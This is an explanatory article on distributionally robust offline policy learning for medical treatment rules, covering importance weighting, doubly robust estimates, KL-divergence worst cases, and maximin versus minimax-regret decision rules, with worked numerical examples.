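# Robust policy learning under distribution shift: how caution can reject useful treatments

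## What is offline policy learning, and what can change before a policy is used?

Offline policy learning uses records of past decisions to find a better rule for making future ones. This rule is called a *policy*, and in medicine it assigns an action, such as a treatment, to each patient based on the hospital's information about that patient. "Offline" means that the algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and tries nothing out on patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that accurate simulators of people are hard to build. An algorithm that experiments on real patients instead may harm them before it has learned much. Researchers have learned policies offline for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, cancer, diabetes and other areas of care. Most of that work has never been put into practice. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement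 Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a field with many policies but little evidence from actual use.

A policy that looks good in old records may do badly on new patients. Robust methods guard against this by judging a policy under unfavourable assumptions about where it will be used. Because they are cautious, they can reject a policy that would have helped. How much caution makes sense depends on which of several quite different things could go wrong between collecting the records and using the policy.

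Suppose hospital A has treated several thousand pneumonia patients, some with a certain drug and some without, and its statisticians use the records to learn a rule for which patients should get the drug. Hospital B, in another region, has few records of its own and wants to use the rule. Most policy learning theory covers only hospital A, because it assumes that future patients come from the same population as the recorded ones. Mandal (2026) observes in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

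### What the records show and what they leave out

Each of hospital A's records holds a patient's features (age, oxygen level, other illnesses), the action the clinicians took and the outcome. The clinicians' way of choosing actions is the *behaviour policy*. It is seldom a fixed rule, so statisticians describe it by probabilities, such as the share of patients with given features who got the drug. Medical statisticians call that share the propensity, and they often call a policy that covers several decisions a dynamic treatment regime. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the two vocabularies and warns that the labels do not supply the assumptions needed to interpret an estimate as causal.

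Every patient has two *potential outcomes*, one with the drug and one without, but the record contains only the one that happened. The *policy value* is the average outcome if everyone were treated according to the policy. It is written $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(\pi(X))]$, where $X$ is a patient's features, $\pi(X)$ is the action assigned by the policy and $Y(a)$ is the potential outcome under action $a$. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating this value from data recorded under a different policy. Policy learning depends on these estimates because it finds the best policy by comparing them.

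### Estimating the value of a rule that nobody followed

This example uses five invented patients from hospital A. The outcome is the number of days each patient spends alive and at home in the thirty days after admission. The clinicians give the drug to half of the severe cases and a third of the mild ones. Under the proposed rule, they would give it to all of the severe cases and none of the mild ones.

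| Patient | Condition | Action | Probability of that action | Days at home | Weight under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | drug | 1/2 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | severe | no drug | 1/2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | mild | no drug | 2/3 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 4 | mild | no drug | 2/3 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 5 | mild | drug | 1/3 | 22 | 0 |

The clinicians at hospital A were not following the rule, but they happened to choose the action it prescribes for patients 1, 3 and 4. *Importance weighting* keeps those patients and multiplies each outcome by one over the probability of the action. Patient 1 counts twice, once for himself and once for the severe patient whom the clinicians left untreated. The estimate is (2 × 16 + 1.5 × 24 + 1.5 × 20) / 5, or 19.6 days, compared with an average of 18 days under the care the five patients actually received. A plain average of the three matching patients would give 20 days, which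 is slightly too high because mild cases are over-represented among them.

The method is unreliable where an action is rare. If the clinicians had given the drug to only one severe patient in twenty, and patient 1 was that one, he would count twenty times and the estimate would be 77.2 days, when the maximum is thirty. Such errors cancel out over many repeated samples, but a hospital has only one sample.

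An alternative is to fit an outcome model, a formula that predicts days at home from features and action, and to average its predictions for the actions the rule would choose. That gives steadier numbers, but they inherit whatever the model gets wrong. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat m(x_i,\pi(x_i))+w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat m(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

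Here $\hat m$ is the model's prediction, $w_i$ is the weight from the table, and the last bracket is the model's error on a patient whose outcome is known. Suppose the model predicts 22 days for untreated mild cases, which is about right, and 20 days for treated severe ones, which is too many. Its predictions alone average 21.2. Patient 1 did four days worse than predicted and has a weight of 2, so the correction lowers the average by 8/5, to 19.6. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 22 days for untreated mild cases and 16 for treated severe ones, but the statisticians have wrongly given patient 1 a weight of 20. Weighting alone gives an absurd 77.2. The doubly robust estimate is still 19.6, because the large weight multiplies an error of zero. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, prove that, in general, the estimate is unbiased if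 either the outcome model or the model of past choices is accurate.

The name "doubly robust" misleads people because "robust" here refers to mistakes in those two models, and both describe hospital A. If four in five of hospital B's patients are severe, the same rule with the same drug yields 17.2 days there, and estimating the 19.6 more carefully would not have revealed this. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) state explicitly in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* that doubly robust estimators do not address a change of environment. To protect against such a change, Mandal keeps the doubly robust scores and adds a separate calculation of the policy's worst-case value, its lowest value over a range of possible settings.

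Even for hospital A, the estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is *coverage*, also called overlap, which means that clinicians sometimes took the actions the policy would choose for the same kinds of patients. Blanchet and colleagues assume that every action had at least some minimum probability of being chosen for every kind of patient. Dudík and colleagues assume only that any action the new policy might choose had some chance of appearing in the data. The second assumption is *no hidden confounding*, which means that among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how the patients would have fared. A statistician can check coverage by counting, but ruling out hidden confounding takes medical judgement, because the data cannot show whether an important feature went unrecorded.

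### When one decision follows another

Intensive care usually involves a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such series, describes a patient's stay as a chain of *states* (summaries of the patient's condition), *actions* and *rewards* (scores for what follows). Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) model sepsis care this way in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the policy picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The only reward comes at the end, and it is positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise.

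The weight for a whole stay is the product of the weights for its steps, so it can grow quickly with the number of steps. If doctors had chosen at random between two options at each of twenty decisions, a patient whose treatment matched the new policy throughout would get a weight of about a million, and roughly one patient in a million would match. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that unweighted versions of the estimators, which do not rescale the weights to limit their size, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A purely model-based estimate was stable but far too high. It scored the learned policy at about 70, on a scale where the doctors' own care scored about 30 and a score of 50 would mean that no patient died. One of the more stable estimators scored the learned policy above the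 doctors, but another, which used no outcome model, showed no such advantage.

### Four sources of error under one word

Researchers call a method "conservative" if it guards against any of four dangers, and their terms don't clearly distinguish these dangers. In *POLAR* (2025), which presents a method for learning treatment sequences from medical records, "distribution shift" means that the learned policy leads to states or actions unlike those in the data. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) use the phrase in much the same way in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. This mismatch can arise even when the policy is used in the same hospital that produced the data. It is a failure of coverage, and it seems better to reserve "distribution shift" for a difference between the setting that produced the data and the one where the policy is used.

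**The records may contain too few data on the actions the policy prefers.** The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained on the sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, while the records held almost no untreated patients who were as sick. The algorithm therefore rated minimal treatment, which was almost untried in these patients, above a treatment with known bad results. Such errors tend to make the new policy look better than it is, because a search for the highest estimate will find estimates that are too high by chance. More records help only if clinicians sometimes take the action in question. The usual remedy is pessimism, which lowers an action's estimated value more when there are fewer data on it.

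Under **covariate shift**, the mix of patients changes, but patients of the same kind respond as before. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports deaths within 28 days in the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone, a steroid, grouped by the breathing support patients needed on entry. Among those on mechanical ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% with usual care. Among those who needed no oxygen, the figures were 17.8% and 14.0%, a difference that chance could explain. If these rates are taken at face value, treating everyone would prevent about 41 deaths per thousand patients in a hospital where half are on ventilators and half need no oxygen. In a hospital where a tenth are on ventilators and the rest need no oxygen, it would add about 22 deaths per thousand.

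A policy of treating only patients on breathing support does not have this weakness, and the pattern behind it seems to hold elsewhere. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* found a benefit in American patients on breathing support and none in those without it, although overall mortality was lower than in the trial. So covariate shift always threatens the estimate of a policy's value, but it need not change which policy is best. Blanchet and colleagues identify two situations in which it does. In the first, a group is so rare in the old data that nobody could learn the right treatment for it. In the second, the form of the rule is restricted to keep it simple or fair, so one instruction has to serve patients who need different things.

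**Concept drift** occurs when patients with the same recorded characteristics begin to respond differently to a treatment. In January 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted two antibody treatments for Covid-19, as Cavazzoni (2022) announced for the agency in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*. The Hill's *Biden administration limits use of two monoclonal antibody treatments* reported that the agency did so because the drugs were "highly unlikely to be active against the omicron variant", which was then circulating widely. A policy learned from the previous year's records would have kept recommending them to the same kinds of patients. Adjusting for age or illness would not have exposed the problem, but a column for the viral variant might have. Because the distinction between concept drift and covariate shift depends partly on what a hospital records, that column would also have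 made this a case of covariate shift, with an unfamiliar kind of patient becoming common.

**Hidden confounding.** Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that leaves out how sick they were can find that a helpful treatment kills, as Gottesman and colleagues warn. For example, two sepsis patients may have identical charts, but one looks worse to the doctor at the bedside and gets vasopressors early for that reason. If such patients die more often, the drug will look more harmful than it is. The bias can run the other way when doctors reserve a harsh treatment for patients who look strong enough to bear it. Either bias makes the estimate wrong for hospital A itself, without any distribution shift, and a larger archive only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Researchers can address this danger directly with sensitivity models, which show how strong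 the unrecorded reasons for treatment would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

Real failures mix changes in who is treated with changes in how similar people respond. *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of early fluids, vasopressors and transfusion for sepsis in a Zambian hospital. Protocols of this type had received part of the credit for falling sepsis mortality in rich countries. In Zambia, 48.1% of patients on the protocol died in hospital, against 33.0% under usual care. Nearly nine in ten patients had HIV, a difference in who the patients were. All but one of the 209 patients were on wards without mechanical ventilators, so those whose lungs filled with fluid had less chance of rescue. This is a difference in how similar patients respond. We cannot tell from the trial how much of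 the harm came from each difference.

A method that addresses one of the four dangers may not address the others. Zhao writes that algorithms that avoid actions with little data cannot make up for records that do not identify a causal effect, and that their conservatism is "not a certificate of clinical safety".

### Conservative estimates and conservative policies

The word "conservative" can also describe either an estimate that is probably lower than a policy's true value or a policy that recommends different treatments than a less cautious one would.

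In the invented data, severe patients spend 16 days at home with the drug and 8 without it. Subtracting three days from every estimate, as a margin for the unknown, lowers these to 13 and 5. The rule still gives severe patients the drug, but the rule's reported value drops from 19.6 days to 16.6. If the deduction instead depends on how often clinicians used each option, it might be ten days for a rarely used drug and one day for the familiar alternative. The estimates then become 6 days with the drug and 7 without it, so the learned rule withholds the drug.

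A low estimate can keep patients from a treatment even when it doesn't change which policy the algorithm recommends. Suppose hospital A's review committee compares the cautious estimate of 16.6 days with the 18 days its patients get now, which it has observed and sees no reason to lower. It will then reject a policy that recommends the right treatment and whose best estimate is 1.6 days better than current care.

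A hospital deciding whether to adopt a new policy can therefore make two mistakes. It can adopt one that harms its patients, as the sepsis protocol did in Zambia, where about fifteen more patients in every hundred died. It can also reject one that would have helped. If a hospital had withheld dexamethasone from its ventilated Covid-19 patients because they might differ from those in the trial, and they did not differ, about twelve more in every hundred would have died.

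## How is a policy's worst-case value calculated?

Distributionally robust methods calculate the margin, which the last example set arbitrarily at three days. An analyst states how far the new setting may differ from the one that produced the records, and the method finds the policy's lowest average outcome across all settings within that distance. This requires a way to measure the distance between settings and a way to search through infinitely many of them.

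### Measuring how far apart two settings are

A common measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which comes from information theory. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of patients and outcomes behind the records, and let $P$ be the distribution in some other setting. Then

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{P_0(z)}$$

where $z$ runs over all combinations of patient features and potential outcomes, and the logarithm is natural. For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they move apart. In the invented example, two in five of hospital A's patients are severe, against four in five at hospital B, and patients of the same kind respond alike. The divergence of B from A is 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. It is not quite a distance in the everyday sense, because the divergence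 of A from B is 0.38.

The *uncertainty set* contains every distribution whose divergence from $P_0$ is at most δ, the *radius*. In symbols, a policy's worst-case value over this set is

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\min_{P:\,D(P\|P_0)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[Y(\pi(X))\big]$$

Because $z$ includes outcomes as well as features, Blanchet and colleagues can cover covariate shift and concept drift with a single set. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same kind of set for sequences of decisions, with a separate KL limit on the distribution of what follows each action in each state.

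Suppose one in ten patients dies after a certain treatment. With a radius of 0.02, the set includes settings in which about one in six dies, and with a radius of 0.2, about one in three. From about 2.3 upwards, it includes a setting in which everyone dies. No radius is large enough to include settings with a kind of patient or an outcome that had no chance of occurring at hospital A, because the divergence of any such setting is infinite.

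### How the worst case reweights outcomes

We can think of the worst case as a setting that an adversary chooses to make the policy do as badly as possible. The adversary can make some combinations of patient and outcome more common and others rarer, by multiplying the probability of each by a factor $L$, but cannot add new outcomes. Making bad outcomes more common lowers the average, but it also uses up some of the permitted divergence.

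Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work out his best choice. They treat a cost that the adversary wants to raise, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. Put a price α on each unit of divergence. The adversary then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[L\,Y]+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[L\log L]-\delta\big)$$

where the expectations are over the original distribution and $\mathbb{E}[L\log L]$ is the KL divergence written in terms of the factors. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives

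$$L=\frac{\exp(-Y/\alpha)}{\mathbb{E}[\exp(-Y/\alpha)]}$$

So the factor rises exponentially as the outcome gets worse. The price α is in the same units as the outcome, and if one patient does worse than another by α units, his factor is about 2.7 times as large. Substituting these factors into the adversary's objective removes $L$ altogether and leaves $-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(-Y/\alpha)]-\alpha\delta$. At any price this number is at or below the worst-case value, and at the best price it equals it:

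$$V_\delta(\pi)=\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-Y(\pi(X))/\alpha)\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}$$

This is the *dual* of the original problem. It replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number. Its only expectation is under the old distribution, which the hospital has records from.

Among the five invented patients, patients 1, 3 and 4 make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the estimate after importance weighting. With a radius of 0.1, a penalty of 3 days gives a value of 17.8 days, and a penalty of 20 days gives 17.3. The highest value is 18.2 days, at a penalty of about 7 days. This is the policy's worst-case value, compared with its ordinary estimate of 19.6 days.

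| Patient | Condition | Days at home | Share of the ordinary estimate | Factor | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | 16 | 40% | 1.51 | 60.4% |
| 4 | mild | 20 | 30% | 0.85 | 25.4% |
| 3 | mild | 24 | 30% | 0.47 | 14.2% |

The adversary has made severe patients more common, which is covariate shift. It has also introduced concept drift by changing the balance between patients 3 and 4, who were both mild and untreated, so that mild patients now do worse on average than they did at hospital A. The adversary considers only outcomes and uses whichever kind of change lowers the average with the least divergence. At a radius of 0.34, which is large enough to include hospital B, the worst-case value is 17.1 days, just under the 17.2 days that the rule actually yields there.

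The method fails if very bad outcomes are not rare enough. Hu and Hong prove that if a cost has a heavy upper tail, its worst-case average is infinite however small the radius. Hospital bills might cause this problem because a few are enormous, but days at home cannot because they lie between 0 and 30.

### Two treatments whose ranking reverses

For normally distributed outcomes the dual has a simple solution. If $Y$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation (SD) $s$, then $\mathbb{E}[\exp(-Y/\alpha)]=\exp(-m/\alpha+s^2/2\alpha^2)$, and the expression to maximise becomes

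$$m-\frac{s^2}{2\alpha}-\alpha\delta$$

A low price makes the middle term large and a high price makes the last term large. They balance at $\alpha=s/\sqrt{2\delta}$, where each equals half of $s\sqrt{2\delta}$. The worst-case value is therefore

$$V_\delta=m-s\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Hu and Hong also show that the worst-case distribution is itself normal, with the same spread and a lower mean. So in this case the adversary lowers everyone's outcome by the same amount.

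Suppose a hospital is choosing between a new drug and standard care, and scores outcomes on a scale where higher is better. Outcomes with the new drug have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Outcomes with standard care have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Radius δ | New drug, worst case | Standard care, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
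| 0.056 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The robust method picks the drug at a radius of 0.02 and standard care at 0.2. The choice switches when the drug's extra deduction, 0.3 × √(2δ), equals its 0.1 advantage in mean, which happens at a radius of 1/18, or about 0.056. The drug's average benefit does not change with the radius. The two worst-case values may also describe different settings, so the switch alone does not tell us whether patients in any one hospital would be better off with standard care.

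The SD here measures how much outcomes differ between patients, not the uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as records accumulate. A trial with a million patients would give a very precise estimate of the drug's mean, but the SD would still be 0.5, so the deduction at a given radius would stay the same. A treatment that works very well for some patients and does little for others will always have a larger deduction than one with uniform results.

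If two treatments have normally distributed outcomes with the same SD, the method lowers both values by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same if the treatment with the higher mean has the smaller SD.

### Learning a robust policy from records

A hospital has to estimate the expectation in the dual from its records. Blanchet and colleagues do this by applying importance weighting to exp(−Y/α) instead of the outcome Y. They then update α with Newton's method until it converges. The computation is easy because the dual objective, as a function of α, has a single peak.

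Blanchet and colleagues point out that an estimator in another paper does not approach the true worst-case value, even with unlimited data, because it weights the outcomes before taking the exponential. In the invented table, that procedure would count patients 2 and 5, whose treatment did not match the rule, as if they had spent no days at home.

To learn a policy, the algorithm alternates between searching for the policy with the lowest weighted average of exp(−Y/α) at the current α and updating α for that policy. Each round leaves the estimated worst-case value the same or higher, but the procedure can stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Finding the best one generally takes too much computation, which is also true of many non-robust methods.

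Blanchet and colleagues prove a bound on the learned policy's regret, which is the gap between its worst-case value and the highest worst-case value of any policy in the class under consideration (all decision trees of a certain depth, for instance). With $n$ records, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many records halve it. They also prove that, with two actions and a radius of up to 0.226, no method can guarantee a faster rate for every distribution that meets their basic assumptions. Their bound does not depend on the radius, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest probability with which clinicians chose any action, so poor coverage slows learning here too.

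This regret compares worst-case values, so a guarantee that it is small does not limit how much patients lose if the feared shift does not occur. More records bring the algorithm closer to the policy with the best worst-case value, but they do not make that policy less cautious.

### When nobody knows how doctors chose treatments

The algorithm of Blanchet and colleagues assumes that the analyst knows the probability of each recorded action. These probabilities are known in a randomised trial, but a hospital has to estimate them from its records, and errors in the estimates directly affect the worst-case value. Kallus, Mao and colleagues address this in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) by adding an outcome model, as in the ordinary doubly robust estimate.

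The dual averages exp(−Y/α) rather than the outcome Y, so a model that predicts days at home is not enough. A model of exp(−Y/α) is correct for only one value of α, so in principle the analyst would need a separate model for every possible α.

To evaluate a single policy, Kallus and colleagues avoid this by first estimating α roughly from weighting alone. They then fit two models at that value only, one for exp(−Y/α) and one for Y·exp(−Y/α). The second helps locate the best α. The doubly robust formula combines both models with the estimated treatment probabilities. Each patient's predictions come from models fitted to other patients, so no prediction relies on a model that has memorised that patient's outcome. The error of the resulting estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ even if the separate models improve more slowly, because their errors affect the estimate as a product.

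This shortcut does not work for learning, because each candidate policy has its own best α. Kallus and colleagues instead use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to find past patients similar to the one in question. Those patients' weighted outcomes approximate the distribution of outcomes for an action, so the algorithm can calculate the average of exp(−Y/α) for any α.

They tested both methods on simulated data with five actions. For evaluation, the gain was clear once there were enough records, and the conference slides, *Doubly Robust Distributional Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, report up to a tenfold reduction in mean squared error. With 10,000 records or more, the new estimator did about as well with estimated treatment probabilities as the methods given the true probabilities. It could be less stable than plain weighting when records were few, the probabilities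 were unknown and the radius was large. For learning, the policy's worst-case value rose by only about 1% at a radius of 0.1, and by less at larger radii. The computing time also grew with the square of the number of records, rather than in direct proportion, as it did for weighting.

Mandal shows that learning can be faster than $1/\sqrt n$ if few patients have a treatment effect close to zero. This is a *margin condition*. These patients are the hard cases, because a small error in the estimated effect can turn a slight benefit into an apparent harm. When they are rare, small errors seldom lead to the wrong treatment. Formally, the share of patients whose average effect is within $t$ of zero must be at most $(t/\eta)^k$ for every $t$ up to some fixed $\eta$, and a larger $k$ means fewer hard cases. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the regret then shrinks in proportion to

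$$n^{-(1+k)/(2+k)}$$

This rate approaches the usual $1/\sqrt n$ as $k$ approaches zero, and $1/n$ as $k$ grows. With $k=1$, using eight times as many records cuts the regret to a quarter, compared with a little over a third at the usual rate.

The proof needs a different algorithm because the bias in the usual estimate of a worst-case value shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, which would cancel any gain. Mandal therefore estimates the dual's parameters on one part of the data and chooses the policy on another. The result also requires that the class of policies include the rule that treats exactly those who benefit, and that the outcome and treatment models be accurate enough not to slow the rate. Mandal's uncertainty set is narrower than that of Blanchet and colleagues, since only the mix of patients may change and the average effect for each kind of patient stays fixed. The condition seems reasonable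 for a drug that clearly helps one group and clearly harms another, but it is less plausible for a treatment with a small effect on nearly everyone.

### What changes in simulations, the estimate or the policy?

A simulation by Blanchet and colleagues shows how the learned policy itself can change. Each of three actions had the highest average outcome in an equal third of the space of patient features. The standard deviations of their outcomes were 0.2 for action 1, 0.5 for action 2 and 0.8 for action 3. From 5,000 records, the ordinary algorithm learned a policy close to the true best one, dividing patients about equally among the three actions. The robust algorithm, with a radius of 0.2, gave action 1 to more kinds of patients and action 3 to fewer.

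This happens because, in the dual with α fixed and normal outcomes, choosing the action with the lowest average of exp(−Y/α) for a patient is the same as choosing the one with the highest mean minus a penalty of $s^2/2\alpha$. If α were 1, the penalty would be 0.02 for action 1 and 0.32 for action 3. A patient would then get action 3 over action 1 only if its mean outcome for that patient was more than 0.30 higher. Patients with a smaller expected gain would miss out on action 3, even though the records correctly showed that it was better for them.

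Another simulation measured how much the robust policy gains in return. The simulation again had three actions, but the boundaries between the groups that should receive them were curved, and the algorithms could learn only straight ones. Blanchet and colleagues trained the robust policy on 2,500 records with a radius of 0.2. They then calculated the worst-case values of this policy and an ordinary one for test radii from 0.02 to 0.40. They also drew 100 random shifts of each size and recorded the lowest average outcome among them. The table gives averages over 1,000 repetitions.

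| Test radius | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, robust policy | 0.2164 | 0.1574 | 0.1170 | 0.0646 |
| Worst case, ordinary policy | 0.2141 | 0.1546 | 0.1132 | 0.0601 |
| Lowest of 100 random shifts, robust policy | 0.2613 | 0.2532 | 0.2461 | 0.2329 |
| Lowest of 100 random shifts, ordinary policy | 0.2602 | 0.2516 | 0.2443 | 0.2305 |

The robust policy's worst-case value falls by 70%, from 0.2164 to 0.0646, as the test radius rises. The training radius was 0.2 throughout, so every column describes the same robust policy, and only the assumption about where patients might be treated changes. The robust policy's lead over the ordinary one is never more than 0.0045, about a thirtieth of that fall. The fall is roughly what the formula for normal outcomes gives with an SD of 0.22. Much of a fall like this reflects variation in outcomes that remains under either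 policy, so that part cannot help a hospital choose between them.

The robust policy's lead was larger when data were scarce. With 500 training records and a test radius of 0.2, its worst-case value was 0.0998, against 0.0852 for the ordinary policy. With 2,500 records, the lead was about a quarter as large. The robust policy also did slightly better at a test radius of 0.02, far below the one it was built for. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that the method may reduce overfitting (fitting accidental patterns in the records), in which case part of its advantage would come from that rather than from protection against a shift.

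At a test radius of 0.40, the robust policy averaged at least 0.2329 under each of 100 random shifts, far above its worst-case value of 0.0646. The worst case is lower because it requires every change to work against the policy, and random shifts seldom come close to that. But in real hospitals, harmful changes can occur together, as sicker patients and poorer equipment did in the Zambian sepsis trial, so the lowest value from the random shifts is not a safe lower limit.

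## Why can a worst-case rule reject a treatment that would help?

In the two-treatment example, the robust method rejects the new drug at a radius of 0.2 because the drug's worst-case value is 0.28, against 0.37 for standard care. These worst cases occur in different hospitals. If each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are independent, standard care still averages 0.50 in the hospital where the drug averages 0.28, and the drug still averages 0.60 in the hospital where standard care averages 0.37. Patients in the second hospital would lose 0.23 on average by staying on standard care. The method does not count this loss because it compares the treatments' worst-case values rather than their outcomes in the same hospital.

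Decision theorists call this rule *maximin* because it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Two other rules compare policies within each setting. The first is based on the *worst-case gain* over current care, and adopts a new policy only if it does better than current care in every setting in the uncertainty set. The second, *minimax regret*, chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a setting is the gap between its average outcome and that of the best available policy there.

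### Three rules for the same two treatments

The drug's average advantage over standard care is 0.10. With independent outcomes, the SD of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. By the formula for normal outcomes, the average advantage can therefore be anywhere within 0.10 ± 0.54√(2δ). At a radius of δ = 0.2, this range runs from −0.24 to 0.44. The drug averages 0.31 and standard care 0.55 at the low end, compared with 0.89 and 0.45 at the high end.

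The hospital's largest regret is 0.24 if it gives everyone the drug and 0.44 if it gives everyone standard care, so the drug is the minimax-regret choice.

| Radius δ | Maximin choice | Worst-case gain from the drug | Largest regret, drug | Largest regret, standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | drug | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | drug | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.056 | either | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
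| 0.2 | standard care | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The worst-case gain turns negative at a radius of about 0.017, well below the radius at which maximin rejects the drug. Requiring a positive worst-case gain is the stricter test in general, because a drug that beats standard care in every setting must also have the higher worst-case value.

Minimax regret selects the drug at every radius in this example because the drug's possible advantage over standard care extends equally far above and below 0.10. Once the uncertainty set is wide enough to include settings where the drug does harm, widening it further raises the maximum regret of both options by the same amount, so standard care's stays 0.2 higher.

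Other outcomes lack this symmetry. A death rate of 10%, for example, can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose that 10% of patients die with a new drug, and that the hospital is sure 15% will die under standard care. At a radius of 0.02, the drug's death rate could lie between about 5% and 16.5%, and minimax regret favours the drug. At a radius of 0.2, it could lie between zero and 33%. The largest regret is then 18 percentage points for the drug and 15 for standard care, so minimax regret rejects the drug too.

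The threshold of 0.017 also depends on the assumption that a patient's outcomes on the drug and on standard care are independent, which nobody can check because each patient receives only one treatment. If the patients who do best on the drug also do best on standard care, the SD of the difference could be as low as 0.30, which would raise the threshold to 0.056. If they do worst on standard care, the SD could be 0.70, which would lower the threshold to 0.010. The minimax regret choice is the drug in all these cases.

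### Bounds and divided treatment

Sometimes an analyst can say only that the average outcome lies between $L_A$ and $U_A$ under treatment A, and between $L_B$ and $U_B$ under treatment B. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, works through this case for two treatments whose intervals overlap. Maximin picks the treatment with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret picks the one whose largest possible regret is smaller. A's largest regret is $U_B-L_A$, which occurs when A is at its lower bound and B is at its upper bound. B's is $U_A-L_B$. A's is smaller exactly when $L_A+U_A$ exceeds $L_B+U_B$, so minimax regret picks the treatment whose interval has the higher midpoint. If a treatment's interval widens equally in both directions, its lower bound falls, which counts against it under maximin, but its midpoint stays the same, so the minimax regret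 choice does not change.

A hospital may also be able to divide its patients between the treatments. Suppose a share $z$ gets B. If B is the better treatment, patients left on A bring the average down by as much as $(1-z)(U_B-L_A)$. If A is better, the loss can be as large as $z(U_A-L_B)$. Raising $z$ shrinks the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

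$$z=\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)}$$

The same reasoning works with bounds on the difference between the treatments. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) gives this form of the rule. In the drug example at a radius of 0.2, this rule gives the drug to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.24) of the patients, or about 65%. The largest regret is then 0.16, compared with 0.24 if everyone gets the drug. Separate bounds for the two treatments would give the drug to 61% of patients, because they allow the drug to be at its best where standard care is at its worst, a combination whose divergence from the records is 0.4, twice the radius.

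The share of patients who get the drug shrinks as the radius grows. Everyone gets it up to a radius of 0.017, 96% get it at 0.02 and 78% at 0.056, and for very large radii the share approaches half. Manski defends dividing patients between treatments as a way to limit the size of both possible errors, much as an investor diversifies. If the hospital divides patients at random, it also runs a trial that will show which treatment works better there. But laws or norms that require equal treatment of equals may forbid dividing patients this way.

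When each treatment's worst case is bounded separately, maximin never splits patients between treatments. In the drug example, it would split them if a single radius covered both treatments, because the two cannot both reach their separate worst-case values within that radius. At a radius of 0.2, maximin would give the drug to about 24% of patients, which raises the worst-case value from 0.37 to 0.40.

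### When no evidence changes the maximin choice

Maximin can favor a familiar policy over an unfamiliar one so strongly that evidence makes no difference. Manski (2024) gives a voting example in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. Each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1, and everyone votes for whichever policy is better for them. The planner knows people's welfare under the current policy but learns about the proposed one only from the vote.

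Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.5 and 90% vote for the change. Those voters must gain, but perhaps very little, and the other 10% may be left with nothing. Average welfare under the new policy therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Maximin keeps the current policy because 0.45 is less than 0.5. It would do so even if 99% voted for the change, since the lower bound would then be 0.495. Minimax regret adopts the change because the largest possible regret is 0.05 from adopting it and 0.45 from refusing it. More generally, Manski shows that minimax regret adopts the change if the share of votes for it exceeds average welfare under the current policy. A population with average welfare of 0.8 would thus keep its policy if 70% voted for change.

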